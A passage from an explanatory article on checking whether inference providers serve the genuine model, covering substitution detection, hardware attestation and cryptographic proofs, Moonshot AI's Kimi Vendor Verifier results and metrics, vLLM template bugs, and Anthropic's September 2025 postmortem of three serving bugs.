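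A provider that recognises a test can also serve the genuine model while it runs. Requests for random digits don't look like ordinary traffic, and a simple classifier that Tian trained recognised 98% of such test questions. His own method avoids recognisable questions by using replies from a normal conversation. The auditor picks some of these replies, sends the same conversation to the official model several times, and checks whether the provider's reply stands out. After four replies, the method detected 81% of substitutions with a false alarm rate of 5.6%, and it cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. But it requires access to the official API, which many customers of shadow APIs don't have.

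### Proving which model ran

Output tests need no cooperation from the provider, but they only give probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that no software-only method reliably catches a provider determined to cheat, and considers special hardware the most robust solution.

Confidential computing hardware keeps the model and the customer's data encrypted while the computer works on them, so the company operating it can neither read nor alter them. It can also report a hash, a short code calculated from the software and weights it has loaded, which the customer compares with a hash of the genuine model. This requires the provider to own suitable chips and use software that outsiders can inspect, and the developer to make the correct hash available.

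Protection slows models moderately, and the slowdown is shrinking. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that output fell by 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on an older chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that protected models on newer chips ran almost as fast as unprotected ones after software tuning.

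A cryptographic proof can show which weights produced an answer without requiring trust in the hardware. The developer or provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each answer then comes with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. *NanoZK* (2026) splits this work into one proof per layer of the network, so that many computers can share it. These proofs can be slow to generate. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the existing system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama 2 7B. The paper's method takes milliseconds because it checks values along a path through the network instead of the whole calculation, but its proofs are 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

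*Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of ways to verify AI systems in use, found that none of four vendors offered full proofs as a product, and judged the cost for the largest models far too high for commercial use. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proof system from November, is designed for commercial APIs. Proving only a small sample of requests takes less computation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this with less than 1% loss of output and no special hardware. Sampling can reveal a provider that often substitutes models, though it may miss a single replaced answer.

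All these methods need help from whoever runs the model. A shadow API that only forwards requests cannot produce a proof itself, so its customers would depend on the original developer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers offer a simple service for checking a model's identity. A proof would need to cover the model's settings as well as its weights, because a proof of the weights alone would have missed the collapse on MedQA if reduced reasoning caused it.

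## Kimi Vendor Verifier: finding faulty deployments of a model

An honest provider running the genuine weights can still deliver a worse model because of a mistake in its software. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes their weights, but few customers have the hardware to use them. The smallest setup Moonshot AI recommends for serving Kimi K2 with long inputs has 16 GPUs, according to *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Most users therefore depend on a provider, and many told Moonshot AI that K2 was calling tools unreliably. A tool call is a structured request, such as for a web search, that software outside the model carries out. An agent may make dozens in one task, and a single failure can spoil the result.

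In 2025, Moonshot AI released a test for comparing providers. The company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes the test's aim as helping customers choose providers based on performance, "not just cost and speed".

### When to call a tool, and how

The first version sends the same 4,000 requests to a provider and to Moonshot AI's own service. Each request contains a conversation and a list of available tools. *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test for the evaluation platform EvalScope, includes a request with a rambling chat about an image and two tools, a web search and a page reader. Moonshot AI's service answered it in text, so a provider's copy that searched the web would have made an extra tool call.

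The software counts the calls that both services made (shared), those only the provider made (extra) and those only Moonshot AI made (missed):

precision = shared / (shared + extra)

recall = shared / (shared + missed)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FLock.io's *Vendor Verifier*, which adapts the test to other models, gives an example with 510 shared calls, 475 extra and 173 missed. Precision is 510/985, or 0.52, and recall is 510/683, or 0.75, so F1 is 0.61. F1 excludes another 842 requests on which neither model called a tool, so a provider can't raise its score by agreeing on the many requests that obviously need no tool.

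The other metric, schema accuracy, is the share of the provider's calls that are well formed. Each tool has a schema, which describes the fields it needs. If a bank's balance checker needs a customer number and the model leaves it out, the call fails. In FLock.io's example, all 985 calls were well formed, although nearly half were extra.

### The results of November 2025

The results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* repository date from 15 November 2025. Moonshot AI compared 15 deployments of K2 0905 with its standard service. Thirteen reached the F1 score of 80% that it considers acceptable, and it published exact scores only for the two that didn't. The table shows a selection of the results.

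| Deployment | F1 | Tool calls | Well-formed calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, standard service | | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| Chutes | at least 80% | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.70% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 544 | 84.47% |

The test needs both metrics because a customer who looked at only one would have missed the problem at either Groq or Together. Groq's calls were all well formed, but its F1 and the call totals imply that it missed about 469 of the 1,274 official calls and made about 237 extra ones. Together's calls came at acceptable times, but 355 of them were malformed.

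Nebius did badly on both. It missed well over half the calls, about 789. It scored 50.60%, barely better than the 48% a provider would have scored by calling a tool on every request.

A provider could also get a perfect score on both metrics even if its model makes the wrong tool calls. F1 records only whether the model called a tool, so picking the wrong tool or searching for the wrong thing still counts as agreement. EvalScope keeps the official calls in its data set so that future metrics can compare their contents.

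### A service that disagrees with itself

Moonshot AI also ran its own service several times and compared the runs. The average F1 was 84% for K2 0905 and about 76% for K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers. The disagreement between these runs is the noise floor, the amount that occurs even when nothing is wrong. If two runs of K2 Thinking each make 1,958 calls, an F1 of 76% means that they share 1,488 and each has 470 that the other lacks. The two runs therefore differ on whether to make a call for about 940 of the 4,000 requests.

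A provider cannot be expected to match Moonshot AI's official service more closely than that service matches itself, so the company accepts any F1 above 73% for K2 Thinking. A faulty deployment can therefore pass. Suppose a provider's copy behaves exactly like the official service, except that the software loses 7% of its tool calls at random. It makes 1,821 calls, 1,384 of them shared with the official service, and passes with an F1 of 73.2%. But an agent that needs 20 calls to finish a task has a 77% chance of losing at least one.

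Fireworks is a possible case in the published results. It made 1,703 calls with K2 Thinking, 255 fewer than the official run, and passed. Because the decision can go either way on many requests, chance would produce some difference, but rarely more than about 60 calls. Something about the deployment therefore differed, though the cause may have been failed requests rather than the model's choices.

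Chutes had the opposite problem. It called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, nearly twice as many as the official service, but still scored 68.10%. A service that called a tool every time would score 66%, only ten points below a perfect copy.

The limit could probably be stricter. The total over 4,000 requests varies little, even though individual decisions vary a lot. The official service's lowest score was 75.81%, so all its runs would have passed a limit of 75%, while a provider that lost more than about 2.6% of its calls would usually have failed. But honest providers use different hardware and software, and a stricter limit might count some harmless differences as faults.

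Another solution is to remove most of the randomness. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) call the K2 scores "coarse statistics" and compare answers token by token instead. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. The auditor feeds the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model and checks which token that copy would have chosen at each position.

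When the provider is honest, more than 98% of its tokens match those of the trusted copy. Where they differ, the auditor measures how much higher the trusted copy scored its own token than the provider's. Harmless rounding differences change the token only when two tokens are nearly tied, whereas a faulty deployment produces larger gaps. The method distinguished 4-bit copies from faithful ones almost perfectly with 300 tokens. Small changes were harder to detect when the hardware also varied. The auditor must be able to run the model, and the provider must accept a seed unless the auditor sets the temperature to zero.

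### Tracing a low score to its cause

A provider can't tell from a low F1 what to fix. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one case from start to finish. A user of vLLM, which is free software for running language models, tried the verifier on K2 0905. The model made 248 tool calls, 218 of them valid, while Moonshot AI's service made 1,286, so the model's F1 can't have been above about 33%.

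The chat template caused most of the missing calls. A prompt for K2 should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the settings that a template explicitly declares, and K2's template hadn't declared the one that adds this marker. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The user found the fault by building the prompt separately and sending it straight to the model, after which most of the failures disappeared. Moonshot AI then declared the setting in the template.

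Empty messages caused a subtler error. vLLM converted each into a list, but the template expected text, so it inserted the list's code into the prompt. Moonshot AI changed the template to accept both text and lists.

vLLM also threw away some calls that the model had got right. K2 is supposed to label its calls in the form "functions.search:2". If an earlier message contained a label such as "search:0", the model sometimes copied that style, and vLLM couldn't read the result. Moonshot AI's own service corrects old labels before the model sees them, and the company advises providers to do the same.

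After the fixes to the template, F1 was 83.57%, almost the same as the official service's agreement with itself. None of the faults were in the weights. Before the fixes, a bank that tested K2 on Moonshot AI's service and then ran the same weights on vLLM would have had an agent that rarely used its tools.

Schema accuracy was still only 76%, with 318 of 1,325 calls invalid. The model sometimes called a tool that wasn't available, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot AI's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the names of available tools when it makes a call. vLLM had no such component, so the official score of 100% reflects the software around the model as well as the model itself. Five other deployments of K2 0905 had schema accuracies between 71.96% and 73.13%, and a missing Enforcer would explain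 their similarity.

Faults like these recur with new models and software. On version 1.2.0 of Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models, Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 tool-calling checks. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* attributes 21 of the failures to Dynamo itself. After fixes, the model failed two checks.

### The 2026 version

Moonshot AI released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the poor results users had reported for K2 Thinking came from wrong sampling settings, so the new version checks the settings first. In thinking mode, the temperature should be 1.0 and top-p 0.95, which restricts the model to the most likely tokens that together have a 95% probability. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the software sends requests with other values,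 and the provider has to reject them. A provider that accepted a different temperature could give customers worse answers without anybody noticing the cause.

Only a provider that passes all these checks goes on to the benchmarks, which Moonshot AI chose to expose particular faults.

| Benchmark | Fault it can expose | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| OCRBench: reading text in images | broken image input, found within five minutes | 91.0 |
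| MMMU Pro Vision: questions about varied images | errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | cache bugs and damage from quantization | 98.4 |
| Tool-call test | calls at the wrong time or in the wrong form | |
| SWE-Bench: repairing software as an agent | failures in long coding tasks | |

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to recalculate them. Errors from a bug there may do little harm in a short answer but build up over a long one, and the mathematics test allows answers of up to 98,304 tokens. The test's high official score also makes faults easier to detect. A provider that scores 90% on a benchmark where the best models score 98% almost certainly has a fault, even though such a benchmark is poor at ranking those models.

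Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent found evidence that short tests can miss such problems. They compared seven deployments of another open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. On a set of difficult science questions, all seven scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, too close to rank. On 89 command-line agent tasks, DigitalOcean's deployment passed 37.1% and the official one passed 53.9%.

The gap came from the longer tasks. DigitalOcean's deployment passed 82.6% of the shortest quarter of tasks, slightly more than the average of five other deployments, but only 13.6% of the longest quarter, compared with an average of 28.2% for the other five. Most of its failures were timeouts, so it may have been slow rather than wrong, but the difference hardly matters to a customer whose agent never finishes.

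Running the full Kimi test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. A provider can run it for each new model or major software update, but hardly every day. Moonshot AI plans a public leaderboard and gives developers of serving software early access to models so that they can find faults before customers do. The scores from November 2025 are of little use for choosing a provider now, because Moonshot AI has since released K3 and, in October 2026, K3.1 Pro (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

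### Three bugs at Anthropic

Developers can also make mistakes when deploying their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had bad service for a whole conversation while others noticed nothing.

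Another bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answers. The third bug came from an attempt to improve how Claude selects tokens. The new code removed a workaround that had been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The software then sometimes dropped the most probable token. Unrelated operations could affect whether this happened, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

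Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong token in the middle of a solution may not change the final answer, which is all that many benchmarks grade. The evaluations were also too noisy to detect the bug reliably. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a bug that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about eight questions and lower the score by at most 0.8 percentage points. For a model that normally scores 80%, the standard error is larger, at 1.3 points.

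User reports were the main warning, but they were confusing because each bug had different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. A test before release could not have caught the routing bug's growth on 29 August, because nothing about the model had changed.

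### The developer as the standard

The Kimi verifier treats Moonshot AI's official service as correct. If a bug like Anthropic's had affected that service on the day of the test, a faultless provider would have appeared faulty. A provider that made better decisions than the official service about when to call a tool would also lose points, because F1 measures agreement with that service, not whether a tool was needed.

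Moonshot AI has a commercial interest too, since it sells access to Kimi and competes with the providers it grades. It has published the software and half of the tool-call requests, so providers can dispute a score by repeating much of the test, as the vLLM user did. But a dishonest provider could recognise published questions, so the verifier is better suited to finding honest mistakes than deliberate substitution.

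The verifier also tests only whether the model works properly. None of its benchmarks contains harmful requests or compares how the model treats different groups, so a hidden system prompt that weakened K2's refusals could go unnoticed. A bank could use the verifier to rule out providers with broken deployments, but the bank would still have to run its own safety and fairness tests on the endpoint it chose.
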